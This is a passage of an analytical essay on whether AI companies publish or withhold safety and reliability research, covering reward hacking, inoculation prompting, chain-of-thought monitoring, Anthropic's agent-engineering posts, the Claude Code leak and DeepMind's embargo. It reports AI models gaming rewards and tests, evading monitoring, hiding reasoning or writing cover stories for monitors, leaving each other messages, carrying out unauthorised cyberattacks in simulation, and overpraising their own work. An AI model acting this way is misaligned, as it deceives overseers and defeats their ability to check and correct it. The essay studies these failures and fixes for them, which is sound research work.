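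The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours reflects different ways of scoring cheating, not the gain from fixing reward hacking. In the invented example above, the agent's success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those runs are discarded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. After the fix it is 50%, but it could have been anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how many of the 30 tasks it cheated on the agent could have solved honestly. METR did not have a version of Sol that had stopped cheating, so its estimates don't measure how much such a version would achieve. They do show that a developer who ignores cheating can badly misjudge its own model.

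A developer may be able to reduce cheating without new training. METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the wording of its tasks also affect how often a model cheats.

### How inoculation prompting works

Developers can stop reward hacking by repairing the check, but this can be expensive, and they do not find every flaw. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried changing the instructions instead of the flawed training data. Their team included researchers from Anthropic and from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI.

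The team started with programming problems, each paired with a solution that passed the visible test by hard-coding the expected value. Training on these examples ordinarily teaches a model to cheat on programming problems. The team changed each problem by adding an explicit instruction to cheat this way, such as to write code that works on the given test and fails on all other inputs. It left the solutions unchanged, trained the model on the new pairs, and then tested it with prompts that did not include instructions to cheat.

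The idea is that the model learns to cheat only when told to, not whenever it sees a programming problem. A simplified calculation shows why this might work. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, an honest one and a cheating one, and gives the cheating one with probability p. Training on the cheating answer pushes the model towards it by an amount proportional to 1 − p. If the model would cheat 5% of the time on the plain prompt, 1 − p is 0.95. If the added instruction raises p to 90%, 1 − p is only 0.10, so the example changes the model much less.

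If this explanation is right, the instructions that most reliably make a model misbehave before training should also work best in training. Wichers and colleagues found this correlation in four of the five cases they tested, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case doesn't fit the explanation, because the instructions protected the base model Qwen 2 even though none of them made it cheat before training.

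When every training solution given to Qwen 2 was a cheat, all four inoculation prompts led to both more correct programs and less cheating than ordinary training did. With two of the prompts, the model also solved more problems than it had before training. Wichers and colleagues think the model learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the bad solutions without picking up the cheating. Instructions unrelated to cheating, such as one to avoid the programming language C#, worked much worse.

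However, the method is fragile. In a related experiment on flattery, the team got good results by telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct, but much worse results when it changed "behave" to "respond". Longer training may erode the protection. Inoculation also made two of six models more willing to misbehave when a user asked them to, which could help people misuse them. The developer also has to know what kind of cheating to expect before writing the instruction.

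Wichers and colleagues released their code, but anyone who hears the method described can use it without the code, because it only involves adding a sentence to a prompt. Keeping it secret would also have achieved little, because another group, led by Daniel Tan, was testing the same idea. The two groups discovered the overlap, adopted the name Tan suggested, and both published in October 2025. The rediscovery time was therefore close to zero, although both groups belonged to the small community that studies such problems. Earlier work on emergent misalignment had already hinted at the idea.

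### What Anthropic disclosed about its own training

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which traced such misalignment to models cheating in the kind of reinforcement learning Anthropic uses for its products. The study also covered inoculation prompting.

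Outsiders have partly reproduced this. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on Olmo, a family of open models, without Anthropic's production environments (simulated workplaces with tasks and a check that gives rewards). Some of the Olmo models became badly misaligned, but the strength of the effect varied between training runs. The difference from Anthropic's results could come from the models, the environments or chance, and outsiders can't tell which without access to Anthropic's environments.

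For *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Anthropic trained a large model, "Hacker-Opus", on 80 production environments that it knew to be hackable. In simulations, Hacker-Opus carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. The production models that Anthropic put through the same simulations did not do this, according to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón*. The researchers found no evidence that Hacker-Opus tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the task at hand.

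Xataka also describes how the problem arose in Anthropic's ordinary work. In February 2026, while Anthropic was training Mythos Preview, the model began to write comments to a "reviewer" on tasks that had none. It also learned to pile up caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier and changed the environment before continuing.

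By spring, Anthropic was building environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt much of its review process. More than 10% of the environments had some problem, and human reviewers had dismissed some real warnings as false alarms. Anthropic repaired and certified the faulty environments before using them again.

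The public learned of this only on 31 August, when Anthropic released *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A warning in April would have caused Anthropic some embarrassment but would not have revealed how to build an environment. It might also have led other companies to check their own environments. Tom's Hardware reports that the OpenAI models that later broke into Hugging Face had been leaving each other messages since May. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have acted on a warning, but a company that finds such a flaw should assume that its competitors may have it too.

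Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, that models get better at gaming their rewards as they become more capable, and that they may bypass safety guardrails if this raises their score. A check that worked for last year's model may therefore fail with this year's, so developers have to keep repairing environments as models improve.

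### A warning not to punish bad thoughts

A developer can also look for cheating by reading a model's chain of thought. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published a study of this approach. They warned that penalising a model during training for writing that it plans to cheat may lead to obfuscation, where the model still cheats but stops writing down its plans, so the developer loses the warning signs.

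The remedy is to leave the chain of thought out of the reward, much as OpenAI had argued when it announced o1. Unlike inoculation prompting, this approach does not directly teach a model to write better programs, so publishing it gives competitors little help. METR listed this approach among the OpenAI practices it found reassuring when it tested Sol.

The restraint is hard to practise. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by Redwood Research, discusses how Anthropic mistakenly exposed the chain of thought to the reward in 8% of its environments. Redwood speculates that many teams were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It thinks an audit of 100 random samples would probably have caught the mistake. If each sample had an 8% chance of coming from a faulty environment, the chance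 that none of the 100 did would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. As well as publishing warnings, companies need someone to check that their own teams follow them.

Obfuscation also makes it hard to tell whether a fix has worked. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If later models seemed to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people who monitor them. The sources are anonymous and no transcripts have been published, but their accounts describe what METR feared. Someone who publishes a fix for reward hacking should therefore show that the model behaves well when it has no reason to think anyone is checking,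 not only that a monitor catches it less often.

### Agents search for fixes

Companies may soon have agents do much of the search for such fixes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including reward hacking. Two of the three authors were at Anthropic or in its fellows programme.

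For each kind of behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A separate model checked the agent's code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour and received a score, which the other agents could see.

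The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% on a safety benchmark has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The experimenters combined these fractions across three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any fraction is zero, so an agent could not win by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring another. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

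For all ten behaviours, including reward hacking, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The tests show that these methods largely preserve capability, but not that they increase it. The tests also did not cover the long tasks where a fix for reward hacking would be most valuable to customers.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, and their answers covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost roughly $130, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the computers they trained on. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

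Even so, if agents can find a decent fix in a day, a company gains little by keeping a similar one secret. This applies only to behaviours that a benchmark can measure well. When nobody has a good test for a kind of cheating, agents have no reliable score to improve, and the test may be more worth publishing than the fix.

Published research also helped the agents. In one experiment on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), they closed 29.4% of the gap when they had the literature survey and 20.7% without it. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference may be partly luck. But 98% of the methods the agents tried against sycophancy followed the same basic approach, which built on one published paper. A laboratory that publishes a fix therefore also helps other people's agents find new ones.

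The team caught the agents themselves reward hacking in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a more serious danger, that agents could produce convincing safety research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This danger is smaller for fixes that can be tested on clear benchmarks than for open-ended research, though benchmarks can also have flaws.

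In a final experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours, its best attempt used only 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks, so others can repeat the work on open models, but others could not repeat this experiment without the early version of Opus 4.8.

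### Whether companies withhold the most useful fixes

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, argues that companies have a motive to hide this kind of work. Safer models are often more useful, so a company may not want competitors to have a method that reliably reduces reward hacking. Based on several accounts by current and former employees, the author is confident that leading companies keep some safety research internal, but is much less sure why. Ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write a paper, may explain most of it, the author thinks.

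The motive is plausible, but the post does not identify a fix for reward hacking that a company has withheld to protect its sales. There is some published evidence against a general policy of secrecy. Anthropic researchers helped publish inoculation prompting, which improved a model's programming and anyone can copy. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post about Sol, and METR still reported the model's record rate of cheating. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone.

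Published papers can't show how much a company has kept back. They also differ in how much of the work other people can repeat.

| Work | What others can use | What they would need to repeat it fully |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | Method, prompts and code | Nothing private |
| Automated researchers | Method, code and benchmarks | The early version of Opus 4.8, for the last experiment |
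| Hacker-Opus | Account of the results | The 80 environments and the model |
| Repair of Anthropic's environments | Account of what went wrong | The environments and the review process |

The parts outsiders lack are also the most commercially valuable. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that American data companies sell Chinese AI laboratories roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, including reinforcement learning environments. A company that released its repaired environments would give away something its competitors pay for and help them train more capable agents.

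This fits the idea that companies hold back what would help competitors most, but it fits equally well with a concern about speeding up AI development, since the same environments would do that. One way to tell the two motives apart is to see whether a company shares the parts of a repair that have little commercial value, such as a list of common flaws and the tests that find them. A company worried only about speeding up AI development should be willing to share these, at least with other developers. If it refused, commercial interest or fear of embarrassment would be a more likely explanation.

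### Whether others adopted the fixes

Other researchers took up inoculation prompting within months. *Countdown-Code* (2026) applied it to reinforcement learning, which Wichers and colleagues had left to future work. During training, the researchers told two small Qwen models that they could pass an arithmetic task by rewriting the program that checked it. The models did so almost every time, but the cheating almost disappeared when the researchers removed the hint. However, a model that cheats on nearly every training task gets little practice at the task itself, so inoculation is not a full substitute for fixing the environment.

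*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) developed a related method, which gives the model labels describing how its work will be evaluated, and tested it in two small experiments. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used inoculation prompts and found that a different approach, training a model on synthetic documents, did not protect it from emergent misalignment. Publication also let others look for weaknesses. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it. This is a particular concern with inoculation, which works by tying bad behaviour to an instruction.

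It is harder to tell whether competing companies use these fixes in their products. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan compared how often leading models cheated. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places and that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself.

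So more than a year after inoculation prompting became public, some major companies still sold models that cheated in most of these tests. Those companies may not have used the published fixes, or may have used them without success. OpenAI and Anthropic may have better methods that they have not published, or may have spent more on repairing their environments. The scores are consistent with all of these explanations.

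A company could settle this for its own models by training two copies in the same environments, one with the published fix and one without, and reporting how often each cheats and how many tasks each solves honestly. This would also measure the capability gain, which METR's three estimates can't do. A statement of which fix the company used and when, published in the model card it releases with a model, would be easier to produce and would also be evidence. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* collects what 13 Anthropic model cards report about reward hacking. A similar collection for Google, xAI and the makers of open models would show which of them say they adopted a fix. Outsiders could then check whether cheating fell in the next model each company released.

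## Anthropic publishes its engineering advice for agents

Anthropic wrote its studies of reward hacking mostly for researchers. It also publishes posts that explain to software developers how to build agents that fail less often, and much of the advice works with competitors' models. Yet since 2023 Anthropic has had a policy of generally not publishing work that makes AI more capable.

### What the policy covers

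Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three areas. "Capabilities" research makes AI better at any sort of task, for example through more efficient models or better reinforcement learning. Anthropic generally does not publish this work because it does not want to speed up progress. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and "more reliable, robust, and generally aligned with human values". "Alignment science" tests whether such methods work. This wording was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026.

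A technique that halves an agent's errors fits the first two descriptions. The essay acknowledges that alignment techniques are often economically valuable, but gives no rule for deciding such cases.

When the essay came out, a LessWrong reader asked where Anthropic drew the line, and gave an example from interpretability, which Anthropic counts as alignment science. A Stanford laboratory had just published Hyena, a model design meant to handle much longer texts with less computing. Its inventors cited Anthropic's interpretability work and said their own work would not have been possible without progress in interpretability.

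Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company did not consider any research area automatically safe to publish. It weighed the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and had a formal review procedure for difficult cases. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic regarded as safe to publish.

Outsiders therefore know roughly how Anthropic decides, but not how much acceleration it will accept for a given safety benefit, so they can't tell whether a particular post breaks Olah's rules. Conjecture published its project classes and the votes needed to move a project between them, so its staff could at least tell when someone had broken the rules.

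### The "think" tool

In March 2025 Anthropic published a simple technique for making agents more reliable. Besides tools for jobs such as looking up a booking, it gave Claude one called "think", which only records a thought that Claude writes down. The tool itself "does nothing at all", as Willison (2025) remarked in *The "think" tool*.

The "think" tool helps because it lets Claude reason between actions. After looking up a booking, Claude can list the airline's rules that apply and check whether it has all the facts before it cancels anything. Extended thinking, a separate feature, happened before Claude began responding, so it was less suited to information that tools returned later.

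Anthropic tested the technique with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues also used. On the airline tasks, the success rate rose from 37% to 57% when Claude had both the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about requests. On the easier retail tasks, the tool alone raised the rate from 78.3% to 81.2%. Failures fell by about a third on the airline tasks and an eighth on the retail tasks. In a separate test on the software bugs in SWE-bench, the tool improved performance by 1.6% on average.

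Anthropic also measured pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all k attempts, and found that the improvements lasted up to k = 5. How much this matters depends on how large the improvement was at k = 5. If the tool raised the chance of success on every airline task from 37% to 57%, pass^5 would rise only from 0.7% to 6%. If it instead turned a fifth of the tasks from certain failures into certain successes, which an airline would much prefer, pass^5 would rise by 20 percentage points.

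The airline result also doesn't show how much the tool itself contributed. Anthropic tested the tool without the prompt, which helped much less, but didn't test the prompt without the tool. Known errors in the airline tasks make the absolute scores less trustworthy than the difference between them.

Anthropic later added a note to the post recommending extended thinking instead in most cases, because that feature had improved.

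### A team of agents that searches the web

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes how the company built Claude's Research feature, which answers questions that need a lot of searching. A lead agent plans the work and saves the plan in case the conversation grows too long for the model to hold. It then creates subagents, usually three to five, and gives each a different part of the question. They search at the same time, each with its own memory, and report back. The lead agent decides whether to send out more, and a last agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

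On Anthropic's internal test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. The team also used far more tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and that developers pay for. Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many as a chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as a chat, or nearly four times as many as a single agent.

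Much of the gain may come from using these extra tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Measuring what the teamwork added would require letting a single agent use as many tokens as the team. Splitting the work probably helps with some questions. When Anthropic asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team found them, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

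The post also describes failures and how Anthropic addressed them. Early versions created 50 subagents for simple questions, so Anthropic added rules to the prompt about how much effort to spend on each kind of question. Human testers noticed that the agents preferred websites designed to rank well in search engines over more authoritative sources, which the automatic tests had missed. When a tool broke, telling the agent and letting it adapt worked surprisingly well. Anthropic combined this with regular checkpoints so that an agent could resume after an error without starting again. It also had an agent try a badly described tool dozens of times and rewrite the description, after which other agents finished their tasks in 40% less time.

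In August 2023, ARC Evals withheld this kind of account of how its agents failed. Less than two years later, Anthropic published its own, covering much more capable agents, along with example prompts.

### A harness for work that lasts many sessions

A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that writes a large program has to work in several sessions. Each new session starts with no memory of the last. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* proposed a harness that carries the work across the gap:

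1. An "initializer" agent turns the description of the program into a list of features and saves it in a file.
2. A coding agent picks one feature from the list and builds it.
3. Before its session ends, the coding agent leaves files that record the state of the work and what should come next.
4. A new coding agent, with an empty memory, reads those files and takes the next feature.

Agents tend to lose track during long tasks, and in this design no agent has to remember a whole long task. A mistake should also be easier to contain when the agent has changed only one feature in a session. But an error in the files an agent leaves behind can still mislead every later agent.

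In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic described two problems with its agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up early as it approached what it judged to be its context limit, and starting fresh sessions fixed this. Agents also praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre, so an Anthropic engineer added a separate evaluator, which clicked through the finished program as a user would and sent the coding agent a list of faults. At first the evaluator found real faults but dismissed them as unimportant, so the engineer had to rewrite its instructions several times.

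The engineer asked both a single agent and the full harness to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent produced a game that did not respond to the controls. The harness cost more than 20 times as much and produced a game that worked, although the engineer got stuck behind a wall too high to jump. This is one comparison judged by one person, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

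Parts of the harness soon became unnecessary. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so the engineer dropped the fresh sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 could work for more than two hours without the job being divided into stages, so the engineer dropped the stages too. The evaluator remained useful only for work near the limit of what the model could do alone. Anthropic concluded that each part of a harness rests on an assumption about what a model can't do, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

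### Whether the posts fit the policy

The "think" tool is the easiest of these methods to count as alignment work, because its largest gain came on tasks where Claude had to follow an airline's rules. The multi-agent system is the hardest to count, since Anthropic presents it as a way to scale performance and its better results come largely from using more tokens. The harness for long tasks reduces errors, but the follow-up aimed to have Claude build complete applications without human help, which is close to the progress Anthropic said it did not want to speed up.

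Anthropic could reply that the policy covers research, not engineering, and that the word "generally" allows exceptions. The wording supports both points, but neither affects how much a post helps someone build a more capable agent.

A simpler explanation is that the posts are good for business. Developers who build better agents use Claude more, and a customer who replaces a chat with a team of agents buys about 15 times as many tokens. A later post, *Scaling Managed Agents*, opens by directing readers to Anthropic's service for running agents. Some of the advice, such as removing parts of a harness that no longer help, would lower a customer's bill, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, because cheaper agents attract customers too.

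Another explanation is that the ideas were already common, so publishing them revealed little. The evidence for this is good. τ-bench already included the "think" tool, and Anthropic took its sample code from there. Anthropic also said that other developers had arrived at ideas similar to its long-running harness. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, thinks that anyone can build a working version in an evening, and that the hard part is making it secure and able to recover from faults at scale. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found a common structure in five coding agents with public code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. This evidence is weaker because the code dates from March 2026, when all five teams could already have read Anthropic's posts.

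Even a familiar idea becomes more useful once a large company has tested it. Small companies benefit more from this than OpenAI or Google, which can run such tests themselves. Anthropic's posts therefore probably do more to make good agents common than to improve the best ones.

Anthropic may also regard harness advice as less sensitive than training methods. Better training improves the model itself and can carry over to later models, while a harness may lose its value with the next release. Anthropic can also cut off a customer who misuses Claude, whatever harness the customer has built, but it can't do this if someone applies the advice to a model with public weights. However, Anthropic has not kept all its training methods private, since its researchers helped publish inoculation prompting.

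The remaining explanation is that Anthropic counts reliability as safety, as it does in its essay. This fits the rule-following gains from the "think" tool, but it is too broad to serve as a test for what to publish. If everything that makes agents fail less counts as alignment work, the policy would restrict hardly any agent engineering.

Commercial interest and the familiarity of the ideas best explain why Anthropic published the posts, and either would probably have been reason enough. Anthropic's handling of a harness idea that would sell a lot of Claude, but that no other company had found, would help show which reason is stronger. If Anthropic published it promptly, commercial interest would be the stronger one. If it held the idea back, the reason could be caution or a wish to keep the idea for its own products.

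### Claude Code's source becomes public

Anthropic did keep one harness private, the one inside Claude Code, its agent for writing software, but accidentally published it at the end of March 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the leak came only days after the company had accidentally revealed an unreleased model.

Companies usually scramble the code of a product like this before they distribute it, but Anthropic had left a debugging file in a routine update that let anyone recover the original code. *Inside Claude Code* counts more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files, which contained the harness but not the Claude model. SiliconANGLE (2026) lists the agent's design, its connections to tools and its logic for carrying out tasks among the contents. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) adds unreleased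 features and internal data on model performance, and notes that this was the second such leak in just over a year.

Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed human error in packaging the update. It said the leak had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026) reports that the head of Claude Code said staff had done one of several manual steps incorrectly, and that the company was automating more of the process. Anthropic also sent copyright notices to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It withdrew many of the notices after they took down more projects than it had intended.

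The takedown notices could not make the code secret again. *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (Freire, 2026) reports that more than 8,000 copies were removed. But within hours a developer, Sigrid Jin, had used an AI tool to rewrite the program in another language, and in mid-April that version was still public and under active development. Jin had the original code, whereas Broadley had only a description to work from when he rebuilt ARC Evals' agent. The speed of Jin's rewrite therefore shows how fast an agent can copy a harness, not how long competitors would have needed to invent it.

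Independent programmers certainly gained from the leak, but it is less clear that large competitors did. Shrivastava, in *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again*, relays Axios' view that the leak gave every competitor a free education in building such an agent. That is plausible, especially for the production details that Osmani considers the hard part, but it is only a prediction. OpenAI and Google had already made much of their own coding harnesses public. For them, the most valuable part may have been the list of unreleased features, which would help them compete with Anthropic more than it would speed up AI.

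Old versions of the public harnesses are still available, so someone could test whether the leak improved them. The experiment would run the same model in each harness's last version before the leak and in several later versions, then check whether any sudden improvement came from features that first appeared in Claude Code. It would not detect what competitors learned for their private products.

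The leak also had mixed effects on safety. The security company Tanium warned that attackers could study how Claude Code's guardrails worked, but researchers could study them too. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of eleven coding agents, used the leaked code to examine how Claude Code handles permissions and safety. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a similar study of thirteen agents, had excluded Claude Code because Anthropic had not published its source code.

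eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* argues that a company which keeps its harness closed must think the harness is part of its advantage. Anthropic had good reason to think so, since Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026. It had published general patterns that help customers build agents and withheld the finished product that competes with other companies' agents. A purely commercial policy would have drawn the line in the same place.

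### The missing promise to publish safety research

Critics of Anthropic have complained more about the safety research it may be withholding than about the advice it publishes. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic seemed to have no commitment to publish its safety research. By his count, its large safety team had published only about five papers that year, plus a report on evaluations. He suspected that it was withholding work on supervising very capable models, making them resist attacks and preventing misuse.

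Three of Anthropic's leaders said in interviews that the company shared its safety research, but Stein-Perlman did not consider this a commitment. Olah's rule did not commit the company to publishing either, because under it a net benefit is necessary for publication but not necessarily sufficient. Stein-Perlman thought the pattern fitted a company that put winning the race ahead of making every lab safer. He acknowledged that publishing work on attacks might make Anthropic's own models easier to attack, and suggested that the company could share some methods privately with other labs.

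Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, offered a less suspicious explanation. He had heard that Anthropic was short of people with enough knowledge and discretion to review work that was "probably fine to publish" but not obviously so, and that those it had were busy. Arnold was inclined to believe this, but he also said he would not be surprised if Anthropic was especially slow when publishing would mean losing a competitive advantage.

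A small shortage of reviewers can cause long delays. Suppose researchers finish three papers a month and reviewers can clear two. After a year, 12 papers are waiting, and the next one will wait six months. Outsiders couldn't distinguish such a backlog from a decision to withhold papers. But Anthropic could shorten it by giving more people the time and authority to review, so a shortage that lasts for years becomes a choice. Stein-Perlman made a similar point in reply and added that safety researchers could also choose projects that are safe to share.

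Anthropic has published much more since then. In November 2026, its website listed 51 posts on alignment, 35 on interpretability, 38 from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, and 28 on engineering. These totals cover all years and include short posts, so they can't be compared directly with Stein-Perlman's five papers. But several substantial studies of reward hacking date from 2025 and 2026, including some that are unflattering to Anthropic. It would be hard to argue now that the company publishes very little safety research.

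The larger output also suggests that reviewers are less scarce than before, if a shortage of them was ever the main problem. The engineering posts are weaker evidence of this, because a post about a harness may need less expert review than a study of how to break a model's safeguards. Delays still occur. Anthropic disclosed the April 2026 freeze of its training environments only at the end of August.

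Stein-Perlman's original complaint still applies to the 2023 essay, which mentions a "steady stream" of safety research but doesn't promise to publish any particular kind. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak objects that it ignores the company's incentives and never explains why other laboratories would use the safety work Anthropic did publish. Publishing more papers doesn't resolve either objection, because Anthropic can still hold back the most commercially valuable ones.

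Anthropic could answer much of this without releasing anything dangerous. It could set a deadline for reviewing each safety paper and report once a year how many papers in each area were still waiting and for how long. It could leave out the titles, which one commenter pointed out can themselves reveal how to get around a model's safeguards. If the delays were similar across areas, a shortage of reviewers would be the likely cause. If papers on preventing misuse waited two years while papers with no commercial value came out in two months, Arnold's suspicion about competitive advantage would look much stronger. Caution about helping attackers could also explain some of that difference, though.

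## Google DeepMind's embargo and what secrecy costs outside researchers

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, told a newspaper that the lab was deliberately delaying publication because of competition. Anthropic also took longer to publish some of its safety papers, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it was still reviewing them or holding them back until a competitive advantage ran out.

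### What the Financial Times reported

Google has more reason than most companies to regret publishing its research. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and published it in 2017. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* points out that OpenAI built GPT on the transformer, while Google was late to profit from it.

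On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had become much stricter about publishing research. A summary of its article, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a rule that researchers must get several approvals before publishing. The embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI. DeepMind blocked some other papers entirely, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

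The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release work that might help competitors or that made its Gemini models look weak beside OpenAI's. Sherwood News reports that DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind would have published that research if it cared only about beating OpenAI, so it may also have wanted to avoid a public quarrel. One current researcher, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now.

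DeepMind defended the changes, which suggests that the newspaper had the main facts right. It said it was still committed to advancing research while balancing this against its strategic and competitive interests. According to *Shifting Tides*, Berkowitz's blog post about the article, the company also said that researchers now learn early which work they can publish, so they waste less effort, and that DeepMind still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

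Both kinds of reluctance would affect reliability research. A training method that halved Gemini's errors would help competitors, and a study showing that Gemini behaves differently from run to run would embarrass Google. If DeepMind's main worry were speeding up AI, it would probably hold back the method and release the study, which would warn users and help developers much less than the method would. The scientists described a company reluctant to release either kind of work.

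### What a six-month embargo is worth

An embargo ends, which gives it one clear advantage over the rules at MIRI and Conjecture. Researchers know when they can publish, and nobody has to win a vote to release an old secret.

Whether a six-month embargo is sensible depends on how long others would take to find the method. If they would take two years, DeepMind gets a six-month lead and the public still gets the method 18 months sooner. But if a competitor publishes the same method after 130 days, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI announced o1, DeepMind loses both the lead and the credit more than seven weeks before the embargo ends. The comparison with o1 is imperfect, because a method should stay secret longer if nobody has announced that it exists.

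Six months is a long time to withhold evidence that a product is unsafe. Project Zero, Google's own team for finding security flaws, normally gives other companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. DeepMind could treat a serious weakness in an agent the same way, allowing a short delay for repairs and then publishing. A single embargo for everything "strategic" would delay papers that warn of a flaw for as long as papers that explain how to build a system.

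Google has also been late to publish safety information about models already in use. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes a letter in which British lawmakers complained about the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked Google to publish such reports on a set timetable and to count a model as deployed once the public can use it. Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model. These delays are harder to defend than an embargo on a training method, because the people using the model need the report.

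It is unclear whether DeepMind's embargo still applies. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google was overhauling DeepMind's research strategy. Most of the original authors behind AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had moved to other work within the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. These changes suggest even less interest in research for its own sake, but they don't show how long DeepMind holds papers before publishing them.

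DeepMind has become more open with one partner, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announces a research agreement that includes shared data and ideas, joint papers, and work on monitoring models' chains of thought. This can help the institute's researchers a great deal without helping university laboratories.

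### What employees are allowed to say

A researcher who disagrees with an embargo can't simply publish anyway, because AI companies have their staff sign confidentiality agreements, which trade-secret law supports. The law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, and a reliability technique easily qualifies. It forbids stealing or leaking the secret but doesn't stop another company from discovering the technique independently, so the protection helps the owner only until someone else finds it.

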